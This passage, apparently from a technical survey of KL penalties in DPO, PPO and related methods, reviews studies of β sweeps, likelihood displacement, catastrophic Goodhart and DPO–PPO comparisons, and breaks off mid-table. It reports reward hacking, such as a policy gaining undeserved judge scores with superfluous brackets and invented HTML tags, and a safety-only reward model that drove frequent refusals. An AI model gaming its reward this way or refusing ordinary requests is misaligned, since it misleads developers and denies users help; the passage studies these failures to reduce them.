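Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also examined likelihood displacement, the fall in the log-probability of preferred responses. On held-out data, they plotted the win rate against the average fall and again found a hump, with the best summaries at a moderate fall. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains the reference policy on those same preferred responses, so the average fall approximates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which must grow as the policy leaves the reference. Since total movement was growing too, we can't tell from the plot whether the harm came from displacement or from moving too far in general.

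A stronger pull towards the reference model also did not filter out superficial preferences. Response length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. When a policy can move only a little from the reference, more of that movement apparently goes towards fitting simple features.

Within a given model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward accuracy recorded during training predicted the win rate.

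### How low can β go in DPO?

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, tested seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002 on a more recent model, the supervised version of OLMo 3 7B. For each value, they trained the model for one epoch on 209,000 pairs with the same learning rate, then averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Standard DPO scored best around β = 0.02, and its score dropped sharply at lower values. At 0.002, the model lost almost all its ability.

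Dutulescu and colleagues' own method kept improving as β fell and did best at 0.002, with an average of 47.8, compared with 41.0 for standard DPO at β = 0.1. It gives each token of the dispreferred response a weight between about 0.27 and 0.73, with lower weights for tokens whose gradients overlap more with those of preferred responses. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so weakening the negative gradient overall doesn't explain the whole gain. Much of the damage at low β thus seems to come from the negative gradient acting on tokens that good responses also need, which is the mechanism behind displacement. These results don't show that a policy can safely move any distance from the reference, because benchmark scores don't measure that distance.

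*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports more dramatic changes in a sweep of 13 β values from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three models with seven billion parameters. Mistral-7B's score on logic questions was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 and negative at every other value, including 0.009. Pollanen describes this as a phase transition. The paper calls a larger β more "alignment pressure", although it uses the standard loss, in which a larger β should hold the policy closer to the reference.

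The evidence for such a sharp boundary is weak. The score averages only three questions, and it never rose above 0.16 in the main sweep. At β = 0.006, five runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13. Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly over the same range, and LLaMA-2-7B's logic score stayed negative. There is stronger evidence that LLaMA-2-7B's logic score fell as DPO's preference margin rose, with a correlation of −0.91 across the sweep, so choosing β by the margin would have favoured the models that were worst at logic.

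Pollanen also tested whether earlier values of β affect a model's later performance. Mistral-7B scored 0.29 on logic after 200 steps at β = 0.01, but −0.12 after 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Pollanen calls this dependence on earlier settings hysteresis. But the second run was twice as long, so the extra training may account for some of the drop.

### β also sets the size of DPO's steps

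Pollanen's term makes some sense because β multiplies DPO's gradient, so in a short run a larger β can push the policy further from the reference. Kruzhilov, whose stopping formula predicts this, measured the effect in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with plain gradient descent. At β = 0.0005 the policy barely moved. KL on validation data was highest at β = 0.002, at 0.83 per token, and was 0.54 at β = 0.01.

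OLMo 3 collapsed at β = 0.002, even though the weak gradients at that setting should have protected it. This is probably because Dutulescu and colleagues used AdamW, which partly cancels the effect of weak gradients.

The two roles of β also make the loss misleading. Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 with one at β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KLs differed by a factor of about three and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points. The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin $m$, so at equal loss the run with half the β has about twice the margin. On another dataset, the same kind of pair differed tenfold in KL.

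Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta m}}{2}.$$

This loss has the same minimiser as DPO, but its gradient with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-\beta m)$, without the extra factor of β. The learning rate then sets the step size, and β sets how quickly the gradient weakens as the margin grows. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the new loss beats a well-tuned DPO run. The two gave very similar results with the learning rate adjusted to match.

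### Why equal β doesn't mean equal restraint

One reason is the scale of the reward. In Kruzhilov's conversion, if the probability of preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(\Delta r/s)$, DPO's coefficient corresponds to PPO's coefficient divided by $s$. A standard reward model has $s = 1$. Halving its scores before PPO makes $s = 0.5$, so a PPO coefficient of 0.05 corresponds to a DPO coefficient of 0.1.

Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In units of the original reward, its penalty is β times that standard deviation, so even with β fixed, the penalty weakens as the policy's responses become more alike in quality. Good values of β also vary widely in Dr.GRPO, which omits this division. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tried values from 0 to 0.2 in four set-ups and selected values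 from 0.005 to 0.1.

The learning rate and the length of training also matter. In PPO, β determines the optimum, and these settings affect how fast the policy approaches it. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so stopping halfway would leave about a quarter of the KL. In DPO with one label per pair, β doesn't determine a finite optimum, so the final KL always depends on when training stops. In the DPO sweeps above, a run at β = 0.01 used 209,000 pairs for OLMo 3 and 800 for Mistral-7B.

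### Comparing the curves at equal KL

Realised KL is a fairer basis for comparison than β because it measures how far the policy moved from the reference model, regardless of the reward scale, optimiser or number of steps. For DPO, developers can estimate it after training by sampling responses from the model. They also have to check the units, because most PPO figures are per response, while Kruzhilov's 0.83 is per token, which amounts to 83 for a 100-token response.

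Policies with the same KL can still differ in how much they have been optimised. Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n's KL is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only 5.9 for $n$ = 1,000. PPO needed far more KL both to improve and to over-optimise. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though PPO reached a higher peak gold score. A policy can accumulate KL through changes unrelated to reward. This probably accounts for some of DPO's KL, since Song and colleagues reduced it by up to 40% by adding an on-policy penalty, and win rates rose.

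When quality is plotted against KL, the curves for PPO and DPO have the same general shape, and one formula fits both. Their heights aren't comparable because the PPO study measured an unbounded gold score on varied instructions, the DPO study measured a win rate on summaries, and neither sweep included the other method.

The effects of policy size in PPO and DPO aren't directly comparable, because a DPO policy is also its own reward model. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model the same size when they changed the PPO policy, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL and over-optimised by about the same amount. Smaller DPO policies over-optimised much sooner, but they were also smaller reward models. In the PPO experiments, smaller reward models led to earlier and lower peaks.

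## Can any KL penalty guarantee against over-optimisation?

A very large β trivially prevents over-optimisation because the policy stays at the reference. A useful guarantee would also let the policy improve. Two theoretical papers show that limiting the KL divergence can't guarantee both without further conditions on the reward's errors or on what the data cover.

### Huge scores at almost no KL

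*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. Its results depend on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

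Suppose the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ in a heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in a light-tailed one. A new policy raises that probability to $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average proxy reward rises by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed one, whatever the value of $t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Responses above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
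|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

If the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can keep the whole gain in average reward while its KL divergence from the reference shrinks towards zero. Extreme scores are rare, but not rare enough for the penalty to offset their size. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for every heavy-tailed reward, any gain and any KL limit above zero. At a KL of 0.02, the policy is almost identical to the reference, so average true quality can hardly change if it is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of high reward and almost unchanged quality catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

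Raising the KL coefficient β doesn't prevent over-optimisation when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. The formula for the optimal policy divides by $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy. With a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite at every β, so the regularised objective has no maximum.

With light tails, a limit on KL does limit the gain in proxy reward. If the error is also independent of quality, $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error, and the error does not affect how far quality rises. Kwa and colleagues conclude that true quality can then grow without limit as β falls. Strictly, this requires tails lighter than exponential, because an exponential tail also makes $Z(x)$ infinite once β is small enough.

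The negative result proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that PPO would find them. In the heavy-tailed example, only one in a billion responses from the reference policy scores above 1,000, so PPO would hardly ever sample one to learn from. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and KL would more likely both keep growing. They worry more about runs that hold KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. A policy can still gain reward at a fixed KL by making its rare exploits more extreme, and Kwa and colleagues argue from a toy model that it would sacrifice ordinary quality to do so.

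The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Suppose a developer discards every response whose proxy score is below some threshold. If the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the remaining responses approaches that of the original ones as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from a large error.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

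Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one with 1.4 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

Sampling seldom reaches extreme rewards, so they also ran an automated search for token strings that Starling scored highly. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward for a KL divergence of 13.35. This is a very poor trade-off, though a better search might find strings with a better one.

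A language model with a limited context can write only finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. In practice, though, they can still range widely enough to behave as if they were. Clipping the reward removes this danger but can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an agent that trades stocks.

Light tails alone don't explain why Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. They give an example in which quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 get an extra normal error with variance 4, and all others get an exact score. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and all the tails are light. Yet the highest scores come mostly from mediocre responses, because only those have noisy scores. As optimisation gets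 stronger, average quality approaches a limit of 1 (the paper gives 0). For quality to fall, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, large errors must be associated with bad text.

### Why KL is a poor measure of coverage

The other negative result concerns ignorance about responses that the data hardly include. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues measure how well reference samples cover a policy by the average probability ratio

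$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$, where $C(\pi)$ is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the ratio of their probability under the new policy to their probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, which grows far more slowly than the ratio itself. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 1,000, KL is 0.15 but $C$ is about 100,000.

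The chi-squared divergence, by contrast, is $(C-1)/2$ in the paper's convention, so penalising it also penalises $C$, which limits the reward model's error. This applies the principle of pessimism, under which a learner judges each policy by the least favourable reward that still fits the data.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible responses and 100 preference pairs. The reference model produces a decent response (reward 0.5) 50% of the time and a worthless one (reward 0) 49% of the time. The other two responses have a probability of 0.5% each, and one is excellent (reward 1) while the other is worthless. The learner is given all of this information except which of the two rare responses is the excellent one. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in any pair, and the learner may then assign the high reward to the wrong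 one. The table shows the result of this error under the usual KL penalty and under a mixed penalty that adds the chi-squared divergence to it.

| β | Overrated response, KL | True reward, KL | Overrated response, mixed | True reward, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 24% | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2% | 0.39 |
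| 0.5 | 2% | 0.36 | 1% | 0.31 |

The reference policy earns 0.255. The best KL result at any β is about 0.42 and the best mixed result is about 0.48, so the KL penalty does fairly well here if β is well chosen. But at β = 0.05 it loses all the reward, whereas the mixed penalty does better than the reference throughout the table. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{1/\beta}$, and the mixed optimum only by about $1 + 1/\beta$. At β = 0.05 those limits are about 485 million and 21. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend the failure of DPO to every β.

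PPO has the same optimum as DPO if it uses the same fitted reward and β, so the KL columns apply to both. They also show that displacement can happen without any fault in the optimiser. At β = 0.1, the probability of the decent response falls from 50% to 40%, although it is the best response in the data.

### The chi-squared alternative

To apply the mixed penalty to preference pairs, Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces each log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the loss with

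$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},$$

and clips the resulting reward gap. The logarithm has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can set a probability to exactly zero, and the algebra that turns a reward into a policy then breaks down.

The extra term also counteracts displacement. It multiplies each response's gradient by one plus its probability ratio, so as $y_l$ falls faster than $y_w$, the relative push on $y_w$ grows. If the gradients stayed the same in the earlier example, with squared gradient norms of 4 and 9 and an overlap of 5, $y_w$ would lose about 10% of its probability and then recover. The protection disappears once both responses have become far less likely, because both ratios are then close to zero and the loss is nearly the same as DPO's.

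With a suitable β, χPO's policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient and $n$ is the number of preference pairs. For example, picking the best of ten reference samples gives a $C$ of at most 10, so χPO can compete with it given enough data. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

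The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded implicit rewards and a model that can represent the optimum. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the ideal β depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues prove that no method using only a fixed dataset can offer this kind of guarantee if preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO doesn't provide such a guarantee in general.

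The experiment tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

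At the standard setting of one epoch and β = 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO holds up better under long training or a badly chosen β. Part of this is because χPO stayed much closer to the reference model at the same β. The experiment didn't compare the methods at equal KL or include PPO. Huang and colleagues show in theory that RL with an explicit reward model and a chi-squared penalty has similar guarantees, but they didn't test it experimentally.

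### When the penalty protects the wrong ranking

A strong penalty can preserve the reference policy's wrong ranking, because the reward shifts the log-odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ by only $\Delta r/\beta$. If the reference favours $y_l$ by 5 units of log-probability and the reward gap is 1, the optimal policy favours $y_w$ by 5 at β = 0.1 but $y_l$ by 3 at β = 0.5, with the ranking changing at β = 0.2.

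Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases, and they tried to measure how common these cases are. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, the optimum failed to rank $y_w$ first for 45.5% of the pairs in an UltraFeedback dataset.

The figure is weak evidence of how good the reference policy was. The reference's log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47, while the average shift from the reward, $\Delta r/\beta$, was only 0.2. The figure is therefore almost the same as the share of pairs in which $y_w$ was already less probable under the reference, and a better answer can be less probable just because it is longer. That average shift also implies a reward gap of 0.02, or a 50.5% preference under Bradley–Terry, which suggests that the reward model's scores weren't on the right scale.

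As explained earlier, the claimed difference between DPO and RLHF disappears when the preference probabilities are exact. Yang and colleagues give the same formula for DPO's optimum in an appendix, and they acknowledge that RLHF also favours $y_l$ in these cases.

To prove that the objectives differ, they start from the RLHF optimum, raise the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, and show that the DPO loss falls. But they count only labels that favour $y_w$, so their proof is another example of the known problem of one-sided labels, which doesn't depend on how the reference policy ranks the two responses.

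In DPO specifically, the gradient's weight shrinks as the policy shifts towards $y_w$ relative to the reference, even if the policy still favours $y_l$. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference gives $y_w$ a log-probability 5 lower than $y_l$. When the policy has closed that gap, the gradient still has 76% of its initial weight. If the gap is 47, only 1.8% is left by the time it closes, so a run can stop with a low loss and $y_l$ still more likely. In PPO, the reward gap between the two responses doesn't shrink as the policy moves, but PPO has to sample $y_w$ to reinforce it, which is also hard if the reference makes $y_w$ very unlikely.

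To test the effect of a bad reference, Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO on the remaining pairs reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2, while their method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. CPO subtracts an extra term from $\beta m$ in the DPO loss, so the margin must grow further before the gradient fades.

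It is less clear that CPO works by correcting negative log-odds in the reference. With the ordinary reference, a simpler version of DPO that replaced those negative values with zero scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. CPO's extra term is also proportional to $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + 1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, which would be extremely large for any response of normal length, so the experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities. None of the experiments included PPO.

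### Moving the anchor

If a fixed reference preserves old mistakes, one option is to update it during training. Xu, Fu and colleagues, for example, use a moving average of the policy as the reference. The resets described earlier replace the reference with the current policy at intervals. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets in DPO and GRPO on summarisation. The table shows win rates against reference summaries, judged by the gold reward model.

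| Model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets greatly improved three of the four GRPO models but changed DPO by less than two points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help the policy avoid sharp peaks in a separate reward model, which DPO doesn't have. In a GRPO run, the gradient grew after each reset, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's new responses. The next reset therefore has to wait until some time after the reward stops rising.

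A link between flat regions and accurate rewards has been proved, but only for continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and only if true quality changes smoothly between similar responses. Gradient regularisation could also lead a policy to a region where the reward is flat and wrong, so it offers no general guarantee either.

In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) penalise distance from both the initial policy $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_t$, with weights α and 1 − α. They prove that this is the same as a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, with a Qwen2 model as the judge, ordinary PPO beat the initial model in 80.9% of comparisons. PPO with both penalties beat the initial model in 88.4% without clipping and 90.4% with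 clipping.

He and colleagues attribute the gain to a reference that moves towards better responses, which lets the policy explore regions that the initial model rarely reaches. But the blend doesn't lead to a new destination. If every round reaches its optimum, then

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,e^{r/\beta},$$

and the sequence settles at $\pi_0\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$ after normalisation. This is the ordinary optimum with a coefficient of αβ. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it is the optimum for β = 0.05. The benefit must then come from the path that training takes or from stopping along the way, as with resets. The ordinary optimum's weaknesses under heavy tails and poor coverage remain.

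The same paper turns the objective into supervised learning on the policy's own samples, with each response weighted by $(\pi_0/\pi_t)^{\alpha}\,e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is its advantage. All the weights are positive, so there is no negative gradient. Rare good responses can still lose probability to those the policy samples more often.

### Making the reward more cautious

A learner can also apply pessimism directly to the reward. In the four-response example, it could give each response the lower of its two plausible scores. Both rare responses would then score 0 and the decent one 0.5, so the policy would choose the decent response without any KL penalty. With language models, it is hard to know which scores are plausible. The reward-model ensemble of Fisch and colleagues approximates this approach, but it can help only if its members disagree where they are wrong.

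*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* applies similar caution to prompts by training for the worst-case mixture of prompts close to the training distribution. It has versions for both reward-based RLHF and DPO. This protects against a change in what users ask, but it doesn't correct the score of a response that the reward model overrates.

### Training without a KL term

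A rule that checks whether a final answer is correct avoids many of the problems described above. Its scores are bounded, so they can't have heavy tails, and it can be as reliable on unfamiliar responses as on familiar ones. Ackermann and colleagues note that recent work with such rewards has generally dropped the KL penalty. They cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and Kimi as a model whose developers kept the penalty for stability. This practice fits their GSM8K results, described earlier, in which dropping the penalty did harm only when a model was the judge. In one run with a judge, the policy learnt to get undeserved high scores by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags.

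Rule-based rewards can still encourage the wrong behaviour when they combine several goals. Developers often add a reward for putting the answer in a required format, which is easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. Without regularisation, training over-optimised the format reward, and Qwen2.5-0.5B solved fewer problems than it did with gradient regularisation.

Test accuracy can decline in a longer run even when the reward is for correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the MATH benchmark with a rule-based reward and no regularisation. Between steps 250 and 1,000, test accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest of five groups of questions but fell on the other four, including from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With gradient regularisation, accuracy improved on all five groups over the same period. They describe the decline as a form of reward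 hacking, but it could also be ordinary overfitting to the training questions, which an accurate checker doesn't prevent.

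## What happens when DPO and PPO are compared on the same tasks?

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on dialogue, safety and programming tasks, and PPO did better on all of them. But the methods differed in their training data, the source of their rewards and the amount of tuning. Other studies have changed some of these factors one at a time.

### Every PPO solution is also a DPO solution

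Xu and colleagues first prove that, for any reward model that fits the preference data as well as possible, the policy that maximises PPO's regularised objective also minimises the DPO loss. The formula for the optimal policy implies that this policy's implicit reward equals the reward model's reward up to a constant for each prompt. Its DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss, which is already as low as possible.

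So if PPO can exploit an error in a best-fitting reward model, DPO has a solution with the same fault, even though it uses no explicit reward model. But the theorem only shows that such solutions exist, and training may not reach them.

The theorem also states that DPO has solutions PPO lacks, and the proof is an example with three responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference label ranks the first above the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability and the first has more than zero, so a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 is a solution. PPO can't produce that policy, because the third response has zero probability under the reference, which makes the policy's KL divergence from the reference infinite.

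A real language model gives every response some probability. Suppose the reference produces the third response once in a million times. PPO's optimum is then the same bad policy if the reward model scores the third response 15.3β higher than the first (1.5 at β = 0.1, 15.3 at β = 1). The single label doesn't constrain the third response's score, so such a reward model fits the data perfectly. In general, if the reference gives every response some probability and the reward model can represent any reward, DPO and PPO have the same solutions.

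The first half of the theorem therefore still holds, while the second half becomes a matter of degree. The rarer a response is under the reference policy and the larger β is, the larger the reward error must be before PPO shifts probability to that response. Clipping the reward can rule out errors that large.

Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unlabelled responses, yet PPO gave them low probabilities and found the optimal policy. Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty for the low probabilities. However, the penalty can't push a response below its reference probability, so the reward model must also have scored the correct responses higher than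 the overrated ones.

### Safety training from the same starting model

SafeRLHF is a dataset of paired answers with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful answer when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and then applied DPO and PPO. The scores below come from evaluation models that were not used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

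| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra supervised training on safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | 99.7% |
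| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |

The gap between PPO and DPO shrinks from 44 percentage points to about four when DPO starts from a model with extra supervised training and its data excludes pairs in which both answers are unsafe. The extra training made answers like those in the dataset more likely before DPO began. Removing the unsafe pairs also helped, much as filtering out pairs of similar responses did in the refusal experiment.

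In each round of iterative DPO, a learned reward model labels the current model's new answers, and the latest model becomes the reference. Two rounds matched PPO's safety, so most of DPO's original deficit came from its data. The helpfulness gap remained, and Xu and colleagues don't explain it. PPO reached a helpfulness of 4.47 when it started from the model with extra supervised training.

PPO also depended on which pairs the dataset contained. Without pairs of two unsafe answers, its helpfulness was 5.88 and its safety rate 92.6%. When Xu and colleagues also removed pairs of two safe answers, helpfulness fell to −8.04 because the model often refused to answer. The reward model had learnt only about safety, so it favoured refusals, which are always safe. DPO's helpfulness also fell after this change, but by less.

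### Programming, where DPO collapsed

The largest differences between DPO and PPO came from APPS and CodeContests, two sets of competitive programming problems that use test cases to check each program. The APPS figures are the percentage of problems for which at least one of five programs was correct. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests. All results are for Code Llama 34B.

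| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one epoch on CodeContests, the DPO model generated many meaningless code snippets and solved none of the problems. This is consistent with likelihood displacement in a task with few correct answers, but Xu and colleagues didn't report the probabilities of correct programs, so the cause is uncertain.

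PPO's lead depended on model size. At seven billion parameters, PPO solved 29.4% of introductory APPS problems, compared with 30.0% for the supervised model and 20.9% for iterative DPO.

The result depended even more on implementation. Xu and colleagues started with ordinary PPO with a batch size of 64, then added three changes one at a time. The last column shows how often at least one of 1,000 programs was correct.

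| Version of PPO | HH-RLHF dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO (supervised) | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 21.4% |

Ordinary PPO cut the supervised model's score on introductory APPS problems by more than half, to 18.0%. Iterative DPO scored 34.2%, so a study that tested only this version of PPO would have ranked DPO higher on APPS, the reverse of the actual result. Normalising the advantages, which puts them on a common scale within each batch, recovered most of the lost score. On dialogue, ordinary PPO was already close to the best version.

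The moving reference is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. It trails the policy, so the KL penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves in total. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference can keep the policy too close to the supervised model on hard tasks. Using the moving reference added 3.4 points on programming interview problems and almost nothing on dialogue. Loosening the penalty is also safer in programming, because test cases supply the reward.

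### How much of PPO's lead came from the KL penalty?

Xu and colleagues also varied β, which helps separate the effect of the KL penalty from PPO's other advantages. The dialogue scores come from a separate reward model, and the APPS scores are averages for Code Llama 13B.

| β | PPO, dialogue | DPO, dialogue | PPO, APPS | DPO, APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | – | 13.0% | – |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 | 14.1% | 12.6% |
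| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 | 14.9% | 12.3% |

On dialogue, PPO without the KL penalty scored far above DPO's best result, so very little of PPO's lead came from the penalty. On APPS, the penalty accounted for about two points of the 2.5-point gap between PPO and DPO. PPO was also more sensitive than DPO to the penalty coefficient β. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 removed most of PPO's lead on dialogue, while DPO's score hardly changed.

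These runs still used PPO's clipping and selection of checkpoints by validation score, both of which can limit over-optimisation when β is zero. A longer run without a KL penalty might have produced a worse model.

### What else differed between the methods

On CodeContests, DPO trained on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO could get a new, accurate label for every program the model wrote by running the tests. Iterative DPO did use the tests on APPS, but sampled only five programs per problem. If all five failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so many pairs compared a program the model might never write with one of its own failed attempts.

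PPO also trained for longer on the programming tasks, running for 16 epochs while DPO ran for one, because DPO had already made the model worse by then. The DPO runs used a fixed β of 0.1 and a fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and only the batch size was tuned. A lower learning rate or a supervised loss term might have prevented the collapse, but neither would have given DPO new labels.

DPO was much more sensitive than PPO to the starting model. On APPS, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from the supervised one. With PPO, the scores were 13.8% and 15.1%. A supervised model already assigns reasonable probability to programs like those in the preference pairs, so DPO doesn't have to change it as much.

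On HH-RLHF, a set of ordinary dialogues, the differences were modest. The separate reward model scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718, so iteration closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, a difference that could be due to chance. Human judges preferred PPO by 45% to 29%.

### The same labels and prompts

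Ivison and colleagues removed two of these differences. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs and prompts for both methods. In PPO, the model still generated its own responses and training still used an explicit reward model, but they trained that reward model only on the pairs used for DPO. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks in six categories. The supervised model averaged 56.8.

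| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
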